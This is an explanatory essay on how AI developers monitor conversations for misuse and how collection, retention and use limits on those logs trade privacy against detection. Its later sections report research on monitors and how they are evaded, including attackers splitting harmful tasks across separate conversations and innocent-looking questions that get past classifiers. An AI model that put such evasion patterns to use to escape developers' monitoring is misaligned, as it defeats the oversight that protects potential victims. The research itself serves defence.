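# Collection limits and use limits in AI developers' monitoring of conversations for misuse

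## What do limits on collection and limits on use mean when an AI developer monitors conversations?

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, sell access to large language models, which are programs that answer written requests and, increasingly, carry out tasks on a computer. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models and others through its cloud service. Most users want help with code, letters or homework, but some want help breaking into networks, defrauding people or planning violence. The companies forbid these harmful uses and enforce the ban by checking what users type and what the models answer, mostly with software and sometimes with human readers.

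Three kinds of rules can restrict how an AI developer monitors conversations. A *collection limit* restricts which conversation content the company may record for monitoring. A *retention limit* sets how long the company may keep a record before deleting it. A *use limit* restricts who may read a record, what it may be used for, and with whom the company may share it.

### The path of one prompt

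A person who asks for a program that searches a company's network for machines with an old, unpatched flaw might be a security tester hired by the company or someone who means to break in.

The request, or prompt, reaches the developer's servers from a chat app or through an API (application programming interface), which other companies' software uses to send requests to a model. It then goes to a classifier, a model that estimates how likely a prompt or an answer is to belong to a harmful category. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company's classifiers are versions of Claude with special instructions or training, and several can run at once, each built to detect a different kind of harm. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) also mentions blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal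 material.

Anthropic can use the score to change how Claude responds. If a user seems to be seeking malware, Anthropic can add instructions to the hidden text that guides Claude so that the model answers more cautiously. In a narrow set of cases, it stops the answer altogether. Otherwise, Claude replies and a classifier scores the reply too. Microsoft scores both the user's prompt and the model's reply in real time, and filters the output when a score passes a set threshold.

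So far the company has not needed to keep anything. Next, it either writes the exchange to a log or doesn't, and this is the step that matters most here. OpenAI calls this log the abuse monitoring log in its developer documentation, and it may hold the prompt, the answer and the classifiers' outputs.

A worrying score can produce a flag, which is a mark that a classifier or a person puts on a conversation to show possible misuse. The flagged conversation may then go to human review. At OpenAI, trained reviewers look at the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and the user's behaviour over time, and they can dismiss the case or escalate it. OpenAI says it involves people because automated systems may detect a signal "without fully capturing intent or nuance". In the network-scanning request, the tester and the intruder differ only in intent.

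Developers can also use what monitoring finds to act against a user's account. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* says that on consumer ChatGPT the usual result is a warning or a blocked answer, and that bans are rare. For API models with strong hacking abilities, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a temporary limit on access during a review, once suspicious signals pass a threshold. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million banned accounts between January and June 2026, but this is not a count of dangerous users, because Anthropic also bans accounts for breaking its terms of service or its rules on supported countries. Users can appeal OpenAI's decisions. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people.

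Last, the company deletes the log or keeps it. A flag often means that it keeps the log for longer.

### Where each limit applies

A collection limit applies when the developer writes to the log. OpenAI offers approved business customers Modified Abuse Monitoring, which keeps their prompts and answers out of the abuse log, with a rare exception for images and files. Zero data retention (ZDR) does the same and also turns off some of the storage used by the product's features. The tester's request still goes through the classifiers and gets an answer, but its text is not saved in the abuse log.

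A retention limit restricts how long a developer can keep a log that already exists. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, the company deletes API prompts and answers within 30 days by default, with exceptions that include enforcing its usage policy. This rule doesn't restrict who can read the log before it is deleted. After deletion, the log is unavailable for any use, as it would be under a collection limit.

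A use limit applies whenever somebody wants to open, search or share the record. Microsoft lets its reviewers see stored prompts only if the monitoring system has flagged them or they are part of a potentially abusive pattern. Reviewers retrieve the prompts by individual request number, on secured workstations, and a manager must approve access each time. Companies also combine different kinds of limits. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, which covers its most capable models, pairs a 30-day deletion rule with a small group of approved reviewers and a tamper-proof log of each time a reviewer looks at the record.

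Two of the options OpenAI offers customers show the difference between limiting use and limiting collection. Under Private Retention, OpenAI stores a customer's prompts and answers in an encrypted abuse log but bars human review unless the law requires it. Under Modified Abuse Monitoring, it doesn't store them in that log. OpenAI employees ordinarily read nothing under either option, but Private Retention leaves a stored copy that software can search again later and that a legal demand might reach. Under a further option, Safety Retention, OpenAI may store and read what its classifiers flag as a potential violation, but only for customers it has notified. Its retention of everything else doesn't change.

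### Scanning without storing

Scanning a prompt without keeping anything is a borderline case. The company processes the content but makes no record, so a collection limit as defined above does not forbid the scan, but the scan can still have effects. For example, once Microsoft has approved a customer for modified monitoring, it stops storing the customer's prompts for review and its staff stop reading them. Automated review may continue, and Microsoft may restrict the customer's access if the software finds signs of severe or repeated abuse.

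Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has ruled both ways on a similar question, whether checking data and immediately deleting it interferes with a person's rights. Police cameras read the number plate of every passing car, and software compares it with a list of wanted plates and immediately deletes any that don't match. In 2008, in a case the court summarised as *Statutory regulations in Hesse and Schleswig-Holstein on automatic number plate recognition void*, the judges saw no interference with the driver's rights if the check was prompt and found no match, and the plate was deleted immediately and without a trace. The court abandoned that view in *Automatic number plate recognition II* (2018). The judges reasoned that the police collected non-matching plates deliberately, because the system was meant to check every car, and that each driver could continue unhindered only if the search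 found no match. Still, they held that the interference was considerably less serious because the check lasted seconds and the plate was deleted instantly.

The ruling concerns covert searches by the state, which differ from monitoring by a company whose users have agreed to its terms. It is useful here mainly for its vocabulary. The German judges count reading a license plate as "collection" and treat storage as a separate step. Here, collection means making a record, so a scan that stores nothing stays within a collection limit, even though the German court would count it as collection.

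American writers have mostly asked whether a human could learn anything from the scan. Boyden (2012), in *Can a Computer Intercept Your Email?*, argued that automated processing which leaves no record of a message does not "intercept" it under US communications law, because interception requires at least the potential for human awareness of the contents. Boyden added that such a scan does no privacy harm under most theories of privacy, and that other areas of law should deal with any other harms. Stanley (2012), in *Computers vs. Humans*, a commentary for the American Civil Liberties Union on government eavesdropping, thought that whether the reader was a machine or a human mattered much less than the real-world consequences for the person. Stanley's argument is stronger for misuse monitoring, at least in part, because a classifier can stop an answer before any employee has seen a word. But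 Boyden's distinction still has some force, since nobody can later leak or misread a text that no longer exists.

### Scores and summaries are records too

Kerr (2026) proposed deciding whether a filtered search of data counts as a search in law by asking what information the output exposes to human observation, expressly or implicitly, regardless of how much raw data went through the filter. Under this test, a classifier's scan exposes nothing if it produces no output, but the single word "malware" next to a customer's name exposes information about that customer even if the company discarded the conversation.

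Such a label is an example of *derived data*, which are the scores, categories and summaries that a company computes from a conversation. Derived data can be kept longer than the conversation's text. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* allows the company to keep the text of a consumer chat flagged by its systems for up to two years and the scores for up to seven. The company could therefore hold a score for as much as five years after deleting the text. If the classifier had misjudged the tester, the company could no longer check the score against what the tester wrote.

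Monitoring can also rely heavily on derived data. Anthropic summarises individual interactions, then analyses the summaries for account-level signs of misuse that appear only across many interactions. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an OpenAI safeguard called safety context, which combines safety signals from different conversations. OpenAI also trained that model to refuse more readily with users flagged as potentially high risk, so a flag from one conversation can change the answers a person gets in another.

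The wording of a collection limit therefore matters. OpenAI promises ZDR customers that it will keep "customer content" out of the abuse log, and it lists classifier outputs separately, as metadata derived from that content. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI says that its ZDR-compatible systems evaluate every interaction, and that it receives a signal naming the type of activity when they detect a risk. A promise about text doesn't by itself determine how long OpenAI may keep such a signal.

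### One conversation, three purposes

Monitoring conversations for misuse is easy to confuse with keeping them so that users can return to old chats or so that developers can train the next model. A single stored conversation can serve all three purposes, under different rules for each.

Under Anthropic's consumer rules, for example, when a user deletes a chat, it disappears from the visible history at once and Anthropic clears it from its storage systems within 30 days. If a user allows training, Anthropic can keep a de-identified copy for much longer. Flagged chats have a separate retention period, which applies even if the user refuses training. A similar exception covers "incognito" chats on business accounts, which Anthropic deletes automatically within 30 days unless it has flagged them as violations.

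A collection limit written only for monitoring may therefore achieve little in a consumer app. If the company stopped keeping an abuse log, the same words would still be in the user's chat history. Protecting the user would require a use limit, namely a rule against searching that history for misuse. On the API, data kept for monitoring is easier to separate from data kept for other purposes. OpenAI distinguishes its abuse log from "application state", the data that some features must keep in order to finish a task, and by default it does not train on API data.

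### Consumers and businesses

Consumers get standard terms. When Anthropic changed its terms in 2025, it used a pop-up window to ask existing users to accept them and choose whether the company could train on their chats. Users had until 8 October, after which they had to choose before they could continue using Claude. The choice did not let them opt out of misuse monitoring. OpenAI's European privacy policy likewise lists preventing misuse, "including by monitoring any Content submitted", as one of several purposes.

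Larger businesses can negotiate how their data is kept. A small firm that signs up for an API gets the default terms, while a bank or a hospital may obtain zero data retention (ZDR). Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* (2026) describes OpenAI's version as open to eligible API and enterprise customers. OpenAI requires prior approval and makes these customers responsible for ensuring that their own users obey its policies, so the customers take on part of the monitoring. Developers can also change these terms. In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30 days' retention for its most capable models, including from organisations that had ZDR, although it later exempted some of them while it prepared a system that stores the data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls. The change made no difference to consumers, because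 Anthropic was already keeping their chats.

People whose words end up in a business log often did not negotiate the terms themselves. A patient who writes to a hospital's chatbot, for example, depends on the terms the hospital obtained.

### The question

A reviewer can learn almost nothing from the request for a network scanner alone, but could learn a great deal if the same account had also asked how to hide the scanner's traffic and then how to word a ransom note. OpenAI says that harmful intentions often become clear only across several interactions, and a reviewer can see those interactions together only if someone has kept them. Because the company can't know beforehand which account belongs to the intruder, it must keep the tester's requests as well as the intruder's. The tester's file might list every weak machine in a client's network. A thief would want that list, and a hurried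 reviewer might close the account because of it. Since such records could expose a dangerous user but also harm an innocent one, the company needs to decide whether its rule should stop it from making them or stop people from abusing them.

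## Why have privacy thinkers disagreed about which limit to rely on?

Privacy scholars were debating whether to rely on collection limits or use limits long before AI chatbots were widely used. Most of them had advertisers, data brokers and phone sensors in mind, so their arguments need some adjustment to apply to a company that searches its own logs for misuse.

### Separate principles since 1980

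In September 1980 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted privacy principles for its members. More than a third of the members already had laws on personal data. The governments worried that computer files would be abused and that differing national rules would stop data from crossing borders.

The OECD's *Guidelines on the Protection of Privacy and Transborder Flows of Personal Data* (1980) treat collection and use separately. Under the collection principle, "there should be limits to the collection of personal data", and organisations should collect it lawfully, fairly and, where appropriate, with the person's knowledge or consent. Under the purpose principle, an organisation must state its purpose no later than when it collects the data. The use principle rules out uses incompatible with that purpose unless the person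 agrees or the law authorises them.

The drafters didn't specify how much collection is too much. In a memorandum attached to the guidelines, they tied the limit to "the objectives of the data collector", so a broad objective permits a lot of collection. Preventing misuse is a very broad objective, since almost any prompt might turn out to be relevant. But the drafters didn't think careful use excused everything, since their preface lists unlawful storage of personal data as a human rights violation, alongside abuse and unauthorised disclosure.

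The formula lasted for decades. In *Big Data's Thirst Is Driving Change in Minimization Philosophy*, Clearwater found collection limits in American fair information practices from 1973, the European Union's 1995 directive and the Obama administration's 2012 Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights. The OECD (2013) kept the purpose and use principles word for word when it revised its guidelines.

### The case for regulating use

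Some scholars and executives wanted to rely mainly on use limits because they thought notice and consent had failed. Under that system, a company publishes its terms and the user clicks to agree. Cate and Mayer-Schönberger (2013), in *Notice and Consent in a World of Big Data*, argued that companies overused it and that large-scale data analysis was making the problem worse. Landau (2015) cited an estimate that an average reader would need 244 hours a year to read the privacy policy of every website she visited. Landau also quoted Cate's earlier remark that a company can always get a high response rate by making consent a condition of the service.

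*Big Data and Privacy* (2014) gave the fullest version of the argument. The report came from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of scientists and executives, and grew out of a review that President Obama ordered that January. The council wrote that "only in some fantasy world do users actually read" privacy notices, and it wanted to move the burden of protecting privacy from the user to the company.

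Consumer chatbots support the premise, since someone who opens an app to ask about a rash has no realistic chance to negotiate over the log kept for abuse monitoring. But that doesn't mean the law should concentrate on use, because if a click on "I agree" means so little, it can't justify keeping the chat either. Woodrow Hartzog, interviewed in Tech Policy Press' *What Kafka Can Teach Us About Privacy in the Age of AI*, also thinks that consent has failed and that AI makes the failure worse. Hartzog proposes baseline duties that protect everybody whatever they click, and a ban on keeping certain chats could be one of them.

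People who misuse an AI system would refuse to be monitored, so a developer that recorded only willing users would mostly record people it had no reason to look for. Neither a collection limit nor a use limit on misuse monitoring can therefore depend on each user's consent, even if consent works well enough for advertising.

The next premise was that data often becomes valuable only after somebody has collected it. PCAST argued that nobody can know in advance what a body of data will reveal, because analysts may discover something in it only by combining it with other data or by using a method that doesn't exist yet. Craig Mundie, a senior adviser to Microsoft's chief executive and a member of the council's working group, made a similar case in his 2014 *Foreign Affairs* essay "Privacy Pragmatism". He warned that tight restrictions on collecting and keeping data could deprive society of "a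 hugely valuable resource", as quoted in O'Reilly's *In the age of connected devices*.

Misuse detection is a good example of data becoming valuable only after it is collected, since an intruder's early requests look harmless until later ones reveal their purpose. If one account in 10,000 belongs to an intruder, the company also has to keep the files of the other 9,999, because it can't tell in advance which account is the intruder's.

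The example supports only part of Mundie's argument, though. Mundie was defending uses that nobody had imagined yet, whereas the developer knows exactly what it wants the log for but not which entries will matter. This is a reason to keep conversations for one stated purpose, for about as long as a pattern of misuse takes to show, but not to keep them indefinitely in case they prove useful.

In the opening essay of a Future of Privacy Forum collection, Jules Polonetsky and Omer Tene wanted regulators to ask who gains from a use of data and how certain the gain is. They counted an internet provider's malware checks as a benefit to the customers whose computers it checked, and card companies' fraud detection as a benefit to society. Monitoring chats for misuse looks more like fraud detection, since the person whose chat the company keeps seldom gains anything, while the intended victim of a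 break-in might gain a lot. Because Polonetsky and Tene would discount uncertain benefits, a developer that wants to rely on their argument has to show that its logs help it catch people who misuse its system.

### Does harm come only from use?

PCAST's argument rests mainly on the premise that harm occurs when somebody brings data and a program together and something happens to a person, such as the loss of a job or of insurance. "It is not the data themselves that cause the harm", PCAST wrote, "nor the program itself". The council therefore advised governments to regulate these events. It thought that limits on collection and retention would become increasingly hard to enforce without severe economic damage.

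Its alternative was for companies to attach machine-readable rules that would travel with every copy of the data and anything computed from it. Software would log each access, auditors would check the logs and violators would face legal penalties. Mundie proposed a similar "wrapper" around personal data. *Foreign Affairs* printed a critical reply, *Data Minding*, which objects that people had suggested such wrappers many times in the previous decade with little success. The idea is easier to apply to a single company's abuse log than to data scattered across the economy. For example, Microsoft's rule that a manager must approve each reviewer's access doesn't require a wrapper.

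Regulating use can also help people whom the software misjudges. PCAST suggested accuracy standards, a way for individuals to correct the record, and redress, including money, when an error does enough damage. A security tester who loses an account because a classifier mistook legitimate work for an attack needs these protections. A collection limit would not help the tester, because a classifier can block a request without storing it.

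However, the council defined "use" narrowly. It held that analysis by itself is neither collection nor use, because it doesn't directly touch the individual. By that definition, a developer could run new classifiers over a year of stored chats and give every account a risk score, yet not have used the data until it acted on a score. Most people would probably call that a search, and a broader use limit could restrict it.

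PCAST also made an exception for contexts that are "explicitly private", as when someone discloses health data, and where meaningful consent is possible. It said limits on collection might work there, but added that such consent did not yet exist. Many chats are private in this sense, but meaningful consent is harder to get from consumers than from businesses. A bank's lawyers read the contract before the bank signs up for zero data retention (ZDR), so the bank comes close to meeting both conditions. A consumer asking about a rash has less control over the log, even though it contains more intimate information.

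The council's doubts about enforcing collection limits also apply poorly to chats. They concerned cameras and microphones that pick up far more than their owners need, and sources that look harmless but become revealing when combined. The council conceded that when people create data specifically for a computer, somebody can in principle spot excessive collection at the time. A prompt is that kind of data, and it goes to one company, which decides whether to log it. OpenAI already sells arrangements under which it doesn't log prompts. The drawback of a collection limit here is that the company may miss misuse, which the council never considered.

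### The case for limiting collection

Justin Brookman and G.S. Hans, then at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, defended collection limits in *Why Collection Matters*. They named five threats that arise once a company holds personal data, and argued that internal rules can fully deal with only one of them, the company's own decision to use the data in a new way. The other four come at least partly from people or pressures the company doesn't control.

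The first danger is a data breach, because a larger store of data attracts more thieves and makes a successful theft worse. Brookman and Hans pointed out that the harm goes beyond fraud, since American regulators had already treated the exposure of embarrassing images and private details as an injury. Stolen conversation logs can do harm that is hard to undo. They may contain confessions, which can't be replaced like a stolen card number, or a security tester's list of vulnerable machines, which can't all be fixed quickly. The risk grows with how much data is stored and for how long, so a short retention limit reduces it but doesn't remove it.

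Curious or malicious employees may also misuse collected data. Brookman and Hans cited a Google engineer who read the chat transcripts, contact lists and call logs of several minors and used what he found to manipulate them. They thought cloud services could rule this out only by encrypting the data with keys the company doesn't hold. Human review makes that hard, because reviewers must be able to read flagged conversations. Developers can limit who can read conversations and record what they open, which should deter most snooping, though such records often help only after the fact.

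Their third threat is a new use that the customer never wanted. A company may change its mind, be sold to a new owner, or go bankrupt and sell its assets. American law did not require companies to explain every use when they collected the data, and courts had rarely tested regulators' view that a company may not change its promises retroactively. With chats, the obvious temptation for a developer is to use them for training or advertising.

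In *The Concerted Effort to Remove Data Collection Restrictions*, the security expert Schneier (2014) called the turn towards use limits a lobbying effort by American business. Schneier guessed, and acknowledged it was a guess, that companies feared collection rules more because they believed they could slowly loosen use rules once they had the data. The industry's part in the campaign is documented. Microsoft described meetings it held in Washington, Brussels, Singapore, Sydney and São Paulo, where it promoted a shift away from "collection limitation", and Google's executive chairman sat with Mundie on the council's working group. This involvement is a reason to read the industry's arguments carefully, though they may still be right.

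Companies can loosen collection rules too, as Anthropic did when it overrode some customers' ZDR in June 2026. But a new collection rule applies to future prompts, so a customer who dislikes it can leave before sending any. A new use rule can apply to everything the company already holds, including the chats of people who left long ago. This seems to me the strongest part of Schneier's argument, and it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. *Privacy Nicks* (2024) describes a slower danger, in which people get used to each small intrusion and the law comes to permit whatever they tolerate.

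Brookman and Hans worried most about the fourth threat, government access. Even a company that promises not to misuse a record can't promise to defy a valid legal order, and the OECD's use principle has an exception for such orders.

### Can anyone write the right use rules?

In *Comments on Big Data and Consumer Privacy in the Internet Economy* (2014), Alvaro Bedoya and David Vladeck of Georgetown University's law school criticized the use approach. They noted that a ban on harmful uses works only if somebody can list those uses beforehand. Yet the approach's own advocates kept saying that nobody can foresee what data will be good for, which implies that nobody can foresee the harms either.

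This is a good objection to a rule that permits everything except listed harms. It is weaker against a rule that permits only listed purposes, which is what the OECD wrote in 1980. A developer can promise to open its abuse log only to investigate violations of its usage policy, without having to imagine every way the log could be misused.

The meaning of "violation" can still change. Bedoya and Vladeck recalled that in 1942 Congress repealed the confidentiality of the census, and the Census Bureau gave the War Department block-by-block data on where Japanese Americans lived. The people who answered the census had relied on a use limit, which failed because the government that had made it changed the law. A chat log kept to catch fraud could likewise be used later to search for people whose questions had become suspect.

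Chris Hoofnagle, a privacy law scholar at Berkeley, replied to Mundie in *Slate*. According to O'Reilly, Hoofnagle thought advocates of use regulation were "actually arguing for broad deregulation of information privacy", because companies would collect everything and then judge for themselves which uses were harmful. Hoofnagle added that outsiders could not detect violations. IAPP's *So Glad You Didn't Say That*, a reply to a speech by Mayer-Schönberger, likewise objects to letting a company decide which new uses of its data are acceptable.

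Chat users can't check whether a company is keeping to a use limit. They may notice a ban, but not the search that led to it. They also can't see whether the company is keeping a log it promised not to keep, so Hoofnagle's point counts against unaudited promises of both kinds. Collection limits are easier to audit, though. An auditor who finds a forbidden log knows the company has broken the rule, whereas if the log is allowed, the auditor has to work out who opened it and why.

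None of these critics wanted to drop use limits. Bedoya and Vladeck called them "an essential backstop" and gave the example of the retailer Target, which had worked out from purchases which customers were pregnant. Target would have had the purchase records anyway, so only a ban on medical profiling could have helped. A chat app that shows people their old conversations is in much the same position, because it has to keep them.

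### Do people hold back when they know someone is recording?

The fifth threat Brookman and Hans describe is the chilling effect, in which people avoid lawful speech or reading because they think someone is watching. They feared that people would stop trying out new or controversial ideas, though they argued this without measuring it. They compared constant data collection to the Panopticon, a prison design in which inmates behave because a guard might be looking.

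Jonathon Penney tried to measure the chilling effect of surveillance in a 2016 study of Wikipedia. He compared traffic to articles on terrorism-related subjects before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden's disclosures publicized US government surveillance, and found that it fell afterward. Traffic counts don't show why any particular reader stayed away, and interest in terrorism rises and falls with the news. The readers were also reacting to a government, which can do much worse to them than close an account. On the other hand, a chatbot user is usually logged in and explains the problem in full sentences, and so has more to be nervous about. Only data on chatbot users could show whether they hold back more than Wikipedia's readers did.

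Any such study would need to separate people deterred from misuse from people deterred from asking for legitimate help. A developer wants logging to deter an intruder, but has no reason to want it to deter a woman from asking how to leave a violent husband. A drop in sensitive questions could reflect either, so a raw count wouldn't distinguish them.

Brookman and Hans argued that use limits do little to ease this fear because ordinary users can't see them. They admitted that users can't see deletion either and may not trust it. A collection limit therefore eases the fear only if people know about the limit and believe it. A company that negotiated its contract is more likely to do both than someone using a free app.

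### Is being recorded itself a wrong?

Much of this disagreement is about facts that could be measured, such as how often employees snoop, how often thieves get into the logs, and how much misuse a developer misses when it keeps nothing. According to Clearwater, collecting first and restricting later does no damage to privacy if the collector can be trusted to keep the rules. Whether it can be trusted depends partly on its track record. Supporters of use limits should be less confident in their position if they learn that companies routinely break those limits, as should supporters of collection limits if they learn that companies almost never break use limits.

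Evidence could not settle other parts of the disagreement. Suppose a company encrypts a log of conversations, nobody opens it, no thief or court obtains it, and the company deletes it after 30 days. On PCAST's account, nothing has happened to the user, so there is nothing to regulate. Bedoya and Vladeck disagreed, pointing to the anger of iPhone owners who discovered that their phones had been recording their movements in a file, although the file never went to Apple or anyone else. They argued that privacy includes deciding who gets to hold information about you, and that harm is too narrow a test.

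Brookman and Hans are harder to place in this disagreement than their title suggests. They say that collection alone is enough to engage a person's privacy interest, but four of the threats they describe (breach, snooping, new uses and government access) might happen only after the data is collected. A log secure enough to prevent all four would still leave the threat that comes from being observed at all, in particular what they call an "irrational or inchoately realized dislike of being observed". They also say that the privacy interest need not always outweigh a company's legitimate reasons for holding the data.

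Sceptics would give that dislike little weight. Simon, in *Rethinking Privacy*, criticised "implausibly expansive and rigid conceptions of privacy" and noted that "eyes on the street" can be reassuring. Bambauer, in an essay for the *Yale Law Journal Forum*, argued that treating personal data as a kind of property is unworkable and unprincipled. Helen Nissenbaum's theory, which PCAST cited in support of its own view, offers a middle position, because the test is whether a flow of information fits the norms of the setting it came from. But nobody has settled the norms for chatbots. People use them as a search engine, a colleague and a confidant, sometimes within the same hour, and would expect different things of each.

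The choice between collection limits and use limits matters more for consumers than for businesses. A bank that objects to a developer logging its conversations is worried about what might happen to the logs, and the developer could in principle address that with better security, stricter access and a contract with penalties. Someone who has told a chatbot about a miscarriage may not want a company to have the words at all, and auditing the company's reviewers would not change that.

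## What misuse can be detected if conversations are not kept?

A developer that keeps no conversations can still detect much misuse, because it is often evident from a single request. A classifier can flag an outright request for ransomware, for example, without seeing any earlier conversations. The misuse that goes undetected is mostly the kind that looks harmless in each conversation taken alone. Without records, the developer also cannot go back and check its own decisions.

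### One conversation at a time

A classifier that stores nothing can still read more than the latest message. A model needs the earlier part of a conversation to continue it, so the classifier can score the whole conversation before the developer discards it. For an AI agent, which carries out long tasks on a computer, the conversation may cover hours of commands and results.

Detection works fairly well within one such session. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) report in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* that an ordinary monitor found essentially all attacks contained in a single session when it was allowed to wrongly flag 5% of sessions.

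Misuse is much harder to detect when each request would be innocent coming from most people. In February 2025 OpenAI described a group that used its models at every stage of fraudulent job applications, including cover letters and answers to interview questions. A cover letter contains nothing for a classifier to flag. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that the fraud shows only when somebody compares many applications.

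That team also measured the difficulty by testing Llama Guard, a free classifier made by Meta, on two kinds of harmful prompt. Some were jailbreaks, written to trick a model into answering a request it should refuse, and others were innocent-looking questions whose answers together helped with a harmful task. They scored the classifier by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Llama Guard scored 0.71 on the jailbreaks and 0.60 on the innocent-looking questions. After the researchers trained it on examples of the attacks it would face, the scores rose to 0.89 and 0.76. Better classifiers are therefore worth having, but the innocent-looking questions stayed harder to detect even in conditions that favoured the defender.

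Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, studied the same problem from the attacker's side by giving nine models two harmful tasks. They counted an attempt as successful if the models supplied at least half of what the task required. On average, attempts succeeded 18.7% of the time when the whole task came in one message, 26% when it was spread over one conversation, and 37.4% when it was spread over separate conversations. Using separate conversations did not make Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5.4 noticeably easier to misuse, and two tasks are too few to rank the other models. But at least some models are easier to exploit when they don't retain earlier conversations.

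### Why most flags are wrong

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false flags when misuse is rare. Suppose a developer handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its classifier catches 90% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, so it raises 90 true flags and about 10,000 false ones. If the developer banned every flagged account, it would ban about 110 innocent users for each guilty one.

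A second review that keeps 90% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones would leave 81 true flags and 100 false ones. The chance that a remaining flag is right would rise from under 1% to about 45%, but the review would miss nine cases in addition to the ten the classifier missed.

How much the developer has to store depends partly on whether people or software do the second review. At five minutes a conversation, people would need about 840 hours a day to review the 10,090 flags, or 105 reviewers on eight-hour shifts. Software could review them within seconds, before the developer discards the text, and people could then read the remaining 181 conversations in about 15 hours. The developer would need to keep flagged conversations for these human reviewers, who will reach them hours or days after they took place. Only about one conversation in a thousand is flagged, and confirming flags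 does not justify keeping the rest.

There is some evidence that a second automated check can help this much. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (Akpinar, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested a low-compute classifier, with a language model checking whatever it flagged. On a small set of published chat excerpts, 65.6% of the classifier's flags were correct, compared with 96.6% of those the language model confirmed. On excerpts from a companion app, the share rose from 38.1% to 76.3%, though from a sample of only 100 flags. The study looked for signs of psychological risk in the model's answers, such as claims to be conscious, and used these chats partly because they contained many such signs. A detector of cyberattacks in ordinary traffic would face a much lower base rate.

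Human reviewers may still be useful after that. Anthropic says that people who check flags add value by confirming real misuse and clearing false positives, even as automated review improves.

The worked example also uses an optimistically low false-positive rate. A monitor that wrongly flagged 5% of harmless conversations, the rate Brown and colleagues tolerated for single sessions, would raise about 500,000 false flags a day on the same traffic. The second review would then have to be extremely accurate, or the developer would have to raise the threshold for flagging and miss more attackers.

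### Adding up weak signals

Some conversations are slightly suspicious but don't warrant a flag. A developer can still learn from them by combining the evidence they provide, usually using odds.

Suppose an account starts at odds of 1 to 100,000 of being malicious, and malicious accounts produce a certain kind of suspicious conversation five times as often as innocent ones do. If the conversations are independent of each other, each one multiplies the odds by five. The odds are 1 to 20,000 after one such conversation and 1 to 160 after four, which is still far too low to act on. They are just short of even after seven and about 3.9 to 1 after eight, a probability of nearly 80%.

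The first example follows the same rule. A classifier that flags 90% of malicious conversations and 0.1% of harmless ones is 900 times as likely to flag a malicious conversation as a harmless one, and 900 to 100,000 is the same ratio as 90 to 10,000. Evidence this strong can matter after one or two conversations, but weak evidence has to be combined across many, which requires keeping some record of earlier ones.

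To do this sum, the developer needs to keep only one number for each account, which it updates after each conversation before deleting the text. The calculation alone therefore doesn't justify keeping conversations.

The weak point is the assumption that conversations are independent. A security tester might spend a week on one client's network and have eight conversations that all look suspicious for the same reason. Together they amount to roughly one piece of evidence, so the right odds are about 1 to 20,000, but the running score would still be 3.9 to 1. A reviewer could probably spot the mistake in minutes by reading the conversations, but couldn't spot it from the score alone. Without the text, the developer also couldn't correct old scores after improving its classifier.

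As a compromise, the developer could start keeping an account's text only once its score has passed some level. If that level were five suspicious conversations, where the odds are 1 to 32, the developer could read the later conversations before deciding anything, and would hold no text for the great majority of accounts. It would not have the text of the first five conversations. How much that matters depends on how much an attacker reveals early on, and it would matter a lot if the attacker had finished by then.

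Patterns of misuse are also harder to detect in business accounts. A consumer account usually belongs to one person, but a hospital's chatbot may send thousands of patients' questions through a single account. Eight odd questions from eight patients are not evidence of misuse by any of them, so the developer would need the hospital to pass on an identifier for each patient before it could link questions from the same person.

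### How much detectors gain from history

Three research teams have tested detectors that remember, and each detector kept something different.

In the 2025 benchmark by Brown and colleagues, a detector kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts, and a language model then judged the list as a whole. The simulated users had each sent between 10 and 400 prompts, either all harmless or with harmful ones mixed in. With one model as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. With a smaller model that the team had already trained for the job, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the gain depended heavily on how well the judge could reason about what it read. Attackers could still increase the number of false flags by also sending a lot of harmless material.

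The method lets a developer benefit from past conversations while keeping only thirty prompts, much less than a full history. The selection is unpleasant for an innocent user, though, because it would consist of the most alarming-looking things that person had ever typed, without the ordinary conversations that might explain them.

Isak and Dressman's detector, Magnet, keeps no conversation text. It reads only the model's answers and records, yes or no, whether each answer supplied each item on a list of capabilities that experts consider necessary for particular kinds of attack. It combines these records across all of a user's conversations and flags the user once the records cover enough of the list. In 336 test scenarios, a detector that judged each conversation separately caught 44.6% of the attacks, and 96.2% of its flags were right. Magnet caught 75.0% with nearly the same precision.

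They also compared Magnet with a detector that kept the 20 most suspicious messages. That detector caught 72.0%, so in this test, keeping users' messages had no advantage over keeping a row of yes-or-no marks. This result is important for anyone who wants to limit collection, but the test covered only two types of harm. Magnet can recognise only attacks that an expert has broken down into parts, and the researchers assumed that each attacker used a single account and did not try to evade the detector.

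Magnet's detector also adds marks but never removes them. This does no harm in a short experiment, but over three years a freelance web developer might ask for enough ordinary components to match the list for an attack by chance, and nobody could check the conversations to see that the components belonged to different jobs. A detector of this kind needs a limit on how long it keeps its marks, even though it keeps no conversations.

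The 2026 monitor by Brown and colleagues also looks across accounts. It turns each agent session into a list of numbers representing its meaning, groups sessions with similar numbers, and uses a language model to examine a group when enough suspicion has built up. The researchers hid simulated attacks among 100 times as many harmless conversations. Their monitor caught 65.8% of the attack campaigns, while the best monitor that judged sessions separately caught 55%. Both wrongly flagged 1.47% of harmless conversations.

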